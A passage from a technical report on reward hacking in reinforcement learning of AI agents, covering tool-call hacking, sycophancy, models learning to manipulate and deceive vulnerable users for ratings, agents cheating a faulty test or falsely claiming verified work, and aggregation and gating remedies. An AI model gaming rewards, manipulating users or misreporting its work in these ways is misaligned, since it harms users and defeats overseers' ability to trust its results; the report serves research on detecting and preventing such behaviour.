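An agent can also game a reward by asking questions that look sensible but add no information. Before reinforcement learning, Vijayvargiya and colleagues' CLARITI model often asked about details already in the issue and reused the same templates. For example, such a model might ask which exit code a failed build returned when the code is already in the issue.

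The redundancy check in CLARITI's reward rejects a set of questions if more than half are redundant. The diversity check then compares each question with the others in the set and with questions the model asked about other issues in the same training batch. This second check should catch both stock questions and repeated questions that Ask-F1 counts as relevant.

Early in training, most sets of questions failed the redundancy check. The questions first became less redundant, then more diverse, and then gradually more answerable and relevant. This order is expected if the checks work, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that each check is necessary for the next to measure what it should. However, they tested removing only the answerability and relevance checks, so there is no direct evidence of what the model would have done without the redundancy and diversity checks.

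The reward could also discourage useful questions. Its scores are averages over the questions in a set, so adding a second good question can lower them. For example, error information has a weight of 0.340 and version information 0.163, so adding a question about the version to one about the error lowers the average weight from 0.340 to about 0.25, although the agent learns more. CLARITI went from 1.5 questions per issue to 3.0 during reinforcement learning, so it doesn't seem to have exploited this by asking fewer questions.

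### Asking without using the answer

The training reward in HiL-Bench also doesn't depend on what the agent does after asking a question. An agent that asks one good question about each of five gaps earns 2.5, the maximum, even if it ignores every answer. The Scale AI team doesn't report this behaviour, and the pass rate of its trained models rose, which suggests the models used the answers. But a similar problem has appeared in research agents, which answer questions by searching for information.

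Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call it tool-call hacking. Such agents typically train on a weighted sum of two rewards:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}.$$

One reward checks that the agent's output, including its tool calls, is well formed, and another checks the final answer. Neither checks that the answer depends on what the tools returned, so an agent can run a search, ignore the results and answer from memory. This is harder to notice than misuse of a calculator or a code tool, which tends to produce an error or a wrong value.

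Most of the evidence concerns which tools the agents chose. Ma and colleagues retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool for reading web pages. By a judge model's scores, it also did worse than the original on five of seven sets of questions. (The comparison is rough, because two of those five were in-domain for the original agent.)

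Web search may have been enough for many of the questions, so an agent's reliance on one tool doesn't prove that it ignores the tool's results. A more direct test replaced a tool's results with the word "content". DeepResearcher claimed to have found the information and continued. The agent trained with Ma and colleagues' method marked the result as unhelpful and said it would try another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent, but they show only one example and don't report how often it occurred.

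In one method, the agent has to state after each tool result whether it was helpful and, if so, cite the relevant passages. One of its rewards depends on whether these statements are well formed and the cited passages exist. On its own, this reward would be easy to game, since an agent could call every result unhelpful, cite nothing and still earn it in full.

A second reward therefore tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent called a result helpful, the training software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and rewards the drop in the probability of that verdict, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent called a result unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability instead. A third reward initially depends mostly on whether a judge thinks the cited evidence supports the final answer, then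 shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

The agent trained this way scored higher than the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven sets of questions, for example 67.2 against 61.7 on HotpotQA. It was also less easily distracted by an irrelevant tool, which lowered its score by 1.7 points on a set of biomedical questions, compared with 7.1 for DeepResearcher. These results don't measure how often the agent's answers depended on the evidence. The replacement test also covers only the agent's verdict on a passage. The inserted passage doesn't have to be true, so the test rewards the agent for recognising relevant text but not for doubting a plausible falsehood.

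A similar test could work for clarifying questions, though none of the methods in the previous section uses such a test. In the export example, the simulated user could reply that the program should skip the customer instead of leaving the cell blank. If the agent still wrote the same repair, it evidently hadn't used the answer.

Unlike the reward that Cao and colleagues used, this would also give credit for useful confirmation. If the agent already planned to leave the cell blank and the user agreed, the user's answer would not change the repair, but a different answer should have. This reward would take more computation, because the agent would have to finish the task once for each version of the reply.

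### Pleasing the user

Developers can also ask users directly whether they were satisfied and use the ratings as a reward. Satisfaction is part of the true objective, but a thumbs-up records only what the user thinks at that moment. If an agent says it has fixed and tested the export, the user may approve immediately and discover the missing billing rows a month later. A model can also win approval by flattering users or agreeing with them, a tendency known as sycophancy.

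*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

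Average ratings would barely reveal manipulation of vulnerable users. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of users are vulnerable and that manipulation raises their approval rate from 50% to 100%. Overall approval then rises by one percentage point, and a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will find about two manipulative ones. The rarity of vulnerable users does not weaken the incentive to manipulate them in the same way. GRPO, for example, compares attempts at the same task, so a manipulative attempt with a vulnerable user gets its full advantage over the honest ones.

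A developer might respond with more safety training or with a judge model that filters out manipulative replies, both of which Williams and Carroll note may seem promising. But the filter would be another proxy, and training could favour whatever manipulation the judge misses.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become fawning, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also admitted in that post, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

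OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company told its testers to focus on tone and style and did not ask them to look for sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, which compare versions of a model on real users. Those tests also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure, so they partly measured what the update's training had rewarded.

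The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. We therefore can't tell how much the ratings would have caused alone. Still, the episode shows that ratings from real people aren't enough to protect a reward from gaming.

As one remedy, OpenAI announced that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help with the missing billing rows, because the user would have time to discover that they were missing. But the longer developers wait for a rating, the harder it is to tell which reply led to it, and a user who never notices a mistake will stay satisfied.

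### When the user is simulated

Most of the interaction rewards in this report come from simulated users. Because simulated users differ from people, an agent has further ways to score well without becoming more useful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated users give generous ratings. How easily an agent can exploit this depends on which conversations they overrate.

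Suppose that people would give a careful attempt 0.8 and a careless one 0.4. With just these two attempts in a group, GRPO would treat the ratings from three generous simulators very differently:

| Rater | Careful attempt | Careless attempt | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.4 | Favours care |
| Simulator that adds 0.1 to everything | 0.9 | 0.5 | Favours care equally strongly |
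| Simulator that gives everyone full marks | 1.0 | 1.0 | None |
| Simulator that likes the careless agent's confident tone | 0.8 | 0.9 | Favours carelessness |

The constant bonus cancels out, so harm comes when simulators give equal scores to conversations that people rank differently, or rank them in the opposite order. To predict what an agent will learn from simulators, a developer needs to know whether they rank the same conversations in the same order as people do, not just that they are generous on average.

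Developers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount either, because Seshadri and colleagues found that the errors changed direction with task difficulty. Simulated users also exposed different failures than human users did. A team that trains an agent until it stops failing in simulation may not fix the failures that people encounter.

How a simulator behaves in conversation matters as well as the ratings it gives. An agent can succeed with cooperative simulated users without learning to draw out a missing requirement or recover from a misunderstanding. The clearest evidence that this affects training is that when Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator, people liked the assistant no better than the untrained version.

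Testing an agent with several simulators helps less than it seems to, because simulators resemble one another more than people do. The ratio that Yao and colleagues used has the same limitation. Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o reveals tricks that work on Qwen3-8B but not on GPT-4o. A trick that worked on both would raise the reward in training and in testing, so the ratio would not reveal it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends reserving simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models, and checking claims about real users with people. It also found that tau-bench's pass-or-fail score misses much of what happens in a conversation, so a study with people should measure more than task completion. Developers would have to keep some of the human ratings out of the reward, since an agent that trains on them can learn to game them too.

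## Do several rewards together reduce exploitation, or move it elsewhere?

Developers rarely train an agent on an interaction reward alone. They combine a primary reward, for the main task, with one or more auxiliary rewards for other qualities. A formula called an aggregation rule turns these rewards into the single number used in training. Combining rewards should make exploitation harder, because an agent that exploits one reward may lose on another. But the agent may neglect the difficult reward and collect the easy ones.

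### When a further reward helps

If the tests are weak, rewarding the agent for asking easy questions doesn't discourage fake repairs, because it can ask an easy question and then write the same fake repair. Another reward helps when it measures something the existing rewards don't, and when no low-effort behaviour satisfies all the rewards at once.

There is some direct evidence that this can work. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with rewards for passing tests and for keeping answers short. They then repeated the training with a third reward for code that runs without errors. On one set of problems, with ordinary GRPO, the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile fell from 14.1% to 3.9%. It also fell on the other three sets, and the average share of tests passed changed by between −0.7 and +2.4 percentage points.

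A program that does nothing also runs without errors, so the model could have earned the third reward without attempting the problem. It evidently didn't rely on this, possibly because the reward for passing tests gave partial credit, so a serious attempt at a hard problem usually earned something.

### How the easier reward can take over

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues show how adding rewards can worsen performance on the main task, even if each reward measures something worthwhile. In their simplified model, a primary and an auxiliary reward are each 0 or 1. The policy chooses among an action that favours the primary reward, one that favours the auxiliary reward, and one that earns neither.

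Two numbers describe the situation. The compatibility $\eta$ is the chance that an attempt earns both rewards, and it is the same for both of the useful actions. The primary success rate $\rho$ is the chance that the primary action solves the task in the remaining cases. The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
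|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 10% | 10% |
| Auxiliary reward only | 90% | 0% |
| Primary reward only | 0% | 81% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |
| Average sum of rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The primary action solves the task 91% of the time and the auxiliary action only 10%, yet the auxiliary action has the higher average reward. The averages differ by $(1-\eta)(1-\rho) = 0.09$, the share of attempts in which the primary action earns nothing. The auxiliary action always earns something, and a plain sum of the rewards gives no extra credit for attempting the harder task.

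An aggregation rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the result unchanged, as it does for a sum or an average. Suppose the rule also gives a higher score for one reward than for none, and never a lower score when a reward rises. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO with such a rule converges on the auxiliary action whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, even if the policy starts out strongly favouring the primary action. In outline, they match the two actions' outcomes so that the auxiliary action never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. Since an attempt's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, the auxiliary action has the larger average advantage in every state of the policy.

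In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of taking the primary action and a 5% chance of taking the auxiliary one. Training first makes the primary action more common, so a developer who checked the results early would see the task improving. The auxiliary action then gradually replaces the primary one, reaching a probability of 99% after about 10,000 updates.

The theorem describes where training ends, assuming average updates with no sampling noise. Training can take a very long time to get there, and in one calculation with $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$ it needed a million updates.

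Whether the takeover counts as reward hacking depends on what the user values. If success is worth $w_P$ to the user and the auxiliary quality is worth $w_A$, with $w_P > w_A$, the user loses from the takeover only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. A user who cared about a brief answer almost as much as a correct one could be content with the auxiliary action. That preference would be odd for most tasks, but a plain sum goes further and gives brevity and correctness equal weight.

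The model also assumes that both actions earn the two rewards together equally often. In practice, a careful solution might be right 90% of the time and brief 80% of the time, for a sum of 1.7. A bare guess might always be brief but right only 10% of the time, for a sum of 1.1. Adding the rewards would favour the careful solution. The theorem is therefore most relevant to rewards that are hard to satisfy together.

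### What happened to trained models

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training language models on mathematics and programming problems. In one setting, the auxiliary reward went to answers shorter than 200 tokens, which a developer might want. In another, it went to negative final answers. This imitated a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts. The last three rows use aggregation methods explained later.

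| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: tokens per answer | Negative answers: pass@4 | Share of answers that were negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal average | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
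| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

When the rewards were averaged equally and included one for brevity, the model stopped working out its answers and wrote a nine-token guess. It scored 0.220, and the brevity reward had removed about two-thirds of the success it reached when trained on correctness alone. The untrained model's score of 0.076 is a worse comparison because its answers kept running into a 512-token limit, which probably explains why it scored so low.

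The result was similar in programming. When the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 when it was trained on correctness alone. In examples from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the program printed a constant without reading the input.

Other models didn't always collapse under the brevity reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the equal average still solved more than half of the problems per attempt by reasoning within the limit, though correctness-only training reached 0.766. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness-only training. With the reward for negative answers, the same Qwen model scored about as well as with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 0.044.

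None of these experiments involved a conversation. The auxiliary rewards were also easy to earn without attempting the task, which is true of only some interaction rewards. For instance, an agent can avoid every penalty for burdening the user by staying silent, but it has to identify a planted gap to earn the reward for finding it.

### Why a smaller weight may not be enough

Giving the auxiliary reward less weight can prevent the collapse, but a weight that works for one model can fail for another. On Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues gave the reward for negative answers weights from 0.1 to 0.5. A lower weight delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse, as the table shows.

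Part of the problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong and only one is brief, the brief one gets the same advantage whether the brevity weight is 0.1 or 0.001. The same happens with PPP's bonus when every attempt fails. On problems the model rarely solves, every attempt fails in most groups, so the weight has little effect.

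Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, relative to a primary weight of 1, before training settles on the auxiliary action. These figures are for rewards that an attempt can never earn together ($\eta = 0$):

| Primary success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting mostly with the primary action | GRPO, starting mostly with the auxiliary action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
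| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | below 0.001, if any |

For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the limit equals the success rate. At that limit, the two actions earn the same weighted reward. So in this model, if a developer set the weights to match the user's values, training would lead to the action the user prefers. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on language models only with equal weights, so it's unclear whether this would work in practice.

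Their results for Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward suggest that two things went wrong. The plain sum of rewards was higher for guessing than for careful work. Under that sum, the guessing model earned about 1.21 per attempt (0.207 for correctness and 1.000 for brevity), while the model trained with gating would have earned 1.14.

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 ranked the two models correctly. The model that ended up guessing earned $0.9 \times 0.200 + 0.1 \times 1.000 = 0.28$, while the model trained only on correctness would have earned $0.9 \times 0.503 + 0.1 \times 0.199 = 0.47$. So training ended with behaviour that scored badly even on the reward it was maximising. Better weights can't fix this if they have little effect on GRPO on hard problems.

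The *GDPO* experiments gave a similar result with a much looser limit of 4,000 tokens on mathematics answers. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

### Small bonuses for good questions

Interaction bonuses are often much smaller than the reward for success. If success earns 1 and a good question earns an extra $b$, giving up some success to get the bonus raises the agent's average reward only if its success rate falls by less than $b$. For PPP's bonus of 0.05, the limit is five percentage points.

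Suppose an agent working on the export bug has enough steps left either to read another file or to ask an easy but unnecessary question. If it asks, it has a 50% chance of success and earns 0.55 on average. It earns more by reading the file if that raises its chance of success to 60%, but not if it raises it only to 53%. A small bonus therefore matters most on tasks where the agent's actions barely change the outcome, because it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

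GRPO weakens this protection, because a bonus of any size gets the full advantage in a group where every attempt fails. This is less worrying for questions than for brevity, because a needed question also makes success more likely. The two rewards then mostly favour the same behaviour, which may be one reason PPP's added rewards barely changed its task score. The danger is greater for questions that don't help, so the judge has to recognise them, and some training tasks have to need no questions.

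### Giving each reward equal influence

A reward can also dominate because it varies more than the others. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98, and the first reward would have little effect on training.

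They saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese, and its English output scored 0.99 for readability.

Their method, MO-GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds the results:

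$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(o_g) - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}.$$

Here $o_g$ is one of the attempts in the group and $K$ is the number of rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two rewards. For one Llama model, a judge not used in training preferred the MO-GRPO translations in 68.8% of comparisons with the untrained model's translations. Translations from ordinary GRPO won only 35.6% of their comparisons.

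Designers don't always want every reward to have equal influence. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts and, independently of success, earns a 0.05 bonus in half. In ordinary GRPO, the bonus's correlation with the advantage is about 0.05. MO-GRPO raises it to 0.71, the same as for success, although the designer deliberately made the bonus small.

GDPO also normalises each reward separately, but lets the designer weight the normalised advantages afterwards. A further reason to normalise separately, according to Liu and colleagues, is that GRPO loses information by adding the rewards first. Suppose one of two attempts earns nothing and the other earns one reward. GRPO gives the second attempt an advantage of 0.71, using $G-1$ in the standard deviation, and would still give it 0.71 if it earned two rewards. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two.

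In a tool-use test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and used the correct output format more often. When trained with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the standard deviation altogether, the model never produced the correct format. So leaving out the standard deviation, which fixes the problem with weights in Li and colleagues' theory, may cause other problems.

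Normalising each reward separately doesn't stop models from learning the easy one first, though. In the mathematics experiments in *GDPO*, models trained with either GDPO or GRPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while their correctness fell. Correctness later recovered further with GDPO than with GRPO.

MO-GRPO falls outside the theorem about symmetric rules, because its advantage doesn't depend only on the combined reward. In some of the calculations by Li and colleagues, MO-GRPO kept the primary action where GRPO abandoned it. But their trained models did no better with MO-GRPO, as the row for separate normalisation shows. They didn't test GDPO, which mainly adds a step that divides all the advantages in a batch by one common number. This doesn't change how the rewards compare with each other, so it would probably be vulnerable in the same settings.

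### Constraints and monitors

Another option is to require a minimum level of the auxiliary quality and give no extra reward for exceeding it. Li and colleagues adapted such a method from Moskovitz and co-workers. The training reward is $R_P + \nu R_A$, where $\nu$ starts at 0.5, rises while fewer than half of the answers earn the auxiliary reward, and falls once more than half do.

This sounds well suited to interaction, where a user may want at most two questions but gain little from having none. Yet the mathematics results were almost as bad as those for the plain sum. Once enough answers were brief, $\nu$ fell to zero within about 20 steps, and after that the model trained on correctness alone. It still ended with nine-token guesses, presumably because it had already stopped producing worked solutions and GRPO had none to reinforce. However, two Llama models trained this way with a brevity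 reward kept an accuracy above 0.6.

A constraint can therefore act too late. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) try to detect exploitation as it develops. Their preference model compares answers along several dimensions learned from human preferences. These dimensions seem to correspond roughly to contrasts such as helpfulness versus verbosity. They normalise the advantage for each dimension separately, then add the results with weights that depend on the prompt.

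An answer that exploits one dimension loses to a balanced answer if its weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain. For example, suppose an answer gains 1.5 on one of three equally weighted dimensions. It is 0.3 worse overall if it loses 0.9 on each of the other two, but 0.3 better if it loses only 0.6 on each, and training then favours the exploit. Umer and colleagues contrast this with a single-score reward, which they say must favour the exploit, but they assume that the exploit has the higher single score.

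They therefore add a monitor that tracks what share of the variation between answers comes from each dimension and compares these shares with those at the start of training. If three equal shares became 80%, 10% and 10%, the software could cut the first dimension's weight from 1 to about 0.18 and raise the others to about 1.41. It would also limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour until the shares recover.

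On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares answers to a reference model's, this method won 56.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, while GRPO with a single-score reward model won 41.9%. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 in length against 1,893, so the gain didn't come from verbosity. But the test covers single replies, and nothing ensures that one of the learned dimensions reflects the user's time or the need to ask a question. The monitor could also miss an exploit that every answer shares. For example, if all the answers are equally verbose, they don't vary on that dimension.

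Training can also allow for what a reward leaves out without adding more rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu and colleagues keep a single proxy but assume that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation $r$ to it on the reference policy's behaviour. They then train the agent to do well under whichever of these functions scores it lowest. The lower $r$ is, the more strongly this penalizes departures from the reference policy. This protects good habits the model already has, but staying close to the reference policy won't teach an agent to ask more questions if it already asks too few.

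### Paying auxiliary rewards only after success

The method that held up best in the experiments by Li and colleagues is gating, which gives credit for the auxiliary quality only if the attempt succeeds at the main task. Their version, trust-anchored gating, uses the formula

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a correct and brief answer earns 1, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. In the two-reward model, this scoring rule reverses the theorem's result. Training settles on the primary action for any positive $\lambda$, as long as that action sometimes succeeds and the rewards aren't perfectly compatible.

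On Qwen3-4B, gating kept most of the success of correctness-only training (0.581 against 0.634), and its answers were 44% shorter. The value of $\lambda$ made little difference. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy per attempt stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as $\lambda$ went from 0.25 to 4, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone and 0.119 for the equal average.

Giving some reward to correct but long answers matters. A stricter rule, which gives a reward only when an attempt earns both rewards, also gives nothing for brevity alone, but it left Qwen3-4B with a pass@4 of 0.219 on the brevity task, no better than the plain sum. It gave nothing to a long, correct solution and full reward to a lucky nine-token guess.

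Liu and colleagues also tested gating, with the 4,000-token limit and a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, gating the length reward raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the untrained model's 85.6%. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and over-long answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Gating thus gives up some brevity for more correct answers, which is usually what a designer wants when correctness is the primary reward.

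Gating doesn't limit the auxiliary behaviour to successful attempts. With gating, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to the brevity task were both brief and wrong, even though such answers received no reward. The model seems to have learned to be brief in general. An agent with a gated reward for asking few questions might similarly stop asking questions on hard tasks, where it most needs answers.

The designer also has to choose the primary reward. Li and colleagues propose doing this automatically, by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes its behaviour least. They reason that a reward with an easy exploit pulls the model towards unusual answers. The method chose correctness in every setting they tried, and the auxiliary rewards changed behaviour 2.8 to 23 times as much. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what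 the user wants.

### When the right response is to stop

Gating relies on the primary reward being correct. Consider the broken version of the export task, in which a faulty test requires the program to drop a customer whom the user wants to keep. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for reporting the problem or asking a good question, and 0 otherwise:

| What the agent did | Tests | Conduct | Plain sum | Gated reward |
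|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the customer and reported the faulty test | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kept the customer and asked about the contradiction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dropped the customer without comment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asked an easy question, then dropped the customer anyway | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With gating, GRPO gives both honest attempts an advantage of −0.90, the silent cheat +0.30, and the cheat that asked first +1.51. The plain sum is also flawed because it gives the highest reward to a cheat, but it gives the honest report as much credit as the silent cheat. Gating removes that credit, so the agent has no reason to stop.

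On a solvable task, gating likewise gives nothing to an agent that asks exactly the right question and then makes an unrelated coding mistake.

A designer could gate only some rewards on task success. Gating suits brevity and asking few questions, which are worth little if the work is wrong. Admitting that a task can't be done is valuable when the agent doesn't succeed, so it needs separate credit. But an agent can exploit that credit too. If stopping always earned 0.5, an agent with a 20% chance of success would score higher on average by giving up than by trying. The designer could reward stopping only on tasks known to be impossible, such as those in ImpossibleBench. This requires tasks that someone has deliberately broken, and it works only if the agent can't recognise them by some superficial feature.

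### Scoring honesty separately

Another approach is to keep some rewards separate. In OpenAI's work on "confessions", the model writes a report on its own conduct, and training scores the report's honesty separately from the task.

GRPO could keep the task and honesty rewards separate by calculating an advantage for each. The task advantage would apply only to the tokens of the work, and the honesty advantage only to the tokens of the report. If the scores were added together instead, an agent that failed and admitted it would earn 0 + 1, and one that cheated and hid it would earn 1 + 0. Both would get the same credit, so an agent could make up for dishonesty with a passing test. With separate advantages, a false report would get less credit than a true one however well the task went.

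This method doesn't discourage cheating, because the agent that drops the customer would still get a positive advantage for doing so. But the developer learns about the cheating and can then repair the test or remove the attempt from training. Deducting task reward whenever the agent confesses would link the two rewards again, and the agent could then protect its task reward by hiding what it did, unless the judge could find out anyway.

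The judge is another proxy, but its task is fairly narrow. With a full record of the agent's commands, it can check whether a report mentions a line of code written for one test input, or whether tests the agent claims to have passed ever ran. This would address a complaint from people who tried the PPP agent, which sometimes claimed to have verified work when it couldn't run the tests. Some models may not need much training to report honestly, since the Claude models in Ghosh's experiment described their special cases every time he asked for a report.

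Unlike an outcome reward, credit for such a report would also give the agent a reason to admit an ordinary guess, such as leaving the address cell blank without asking.
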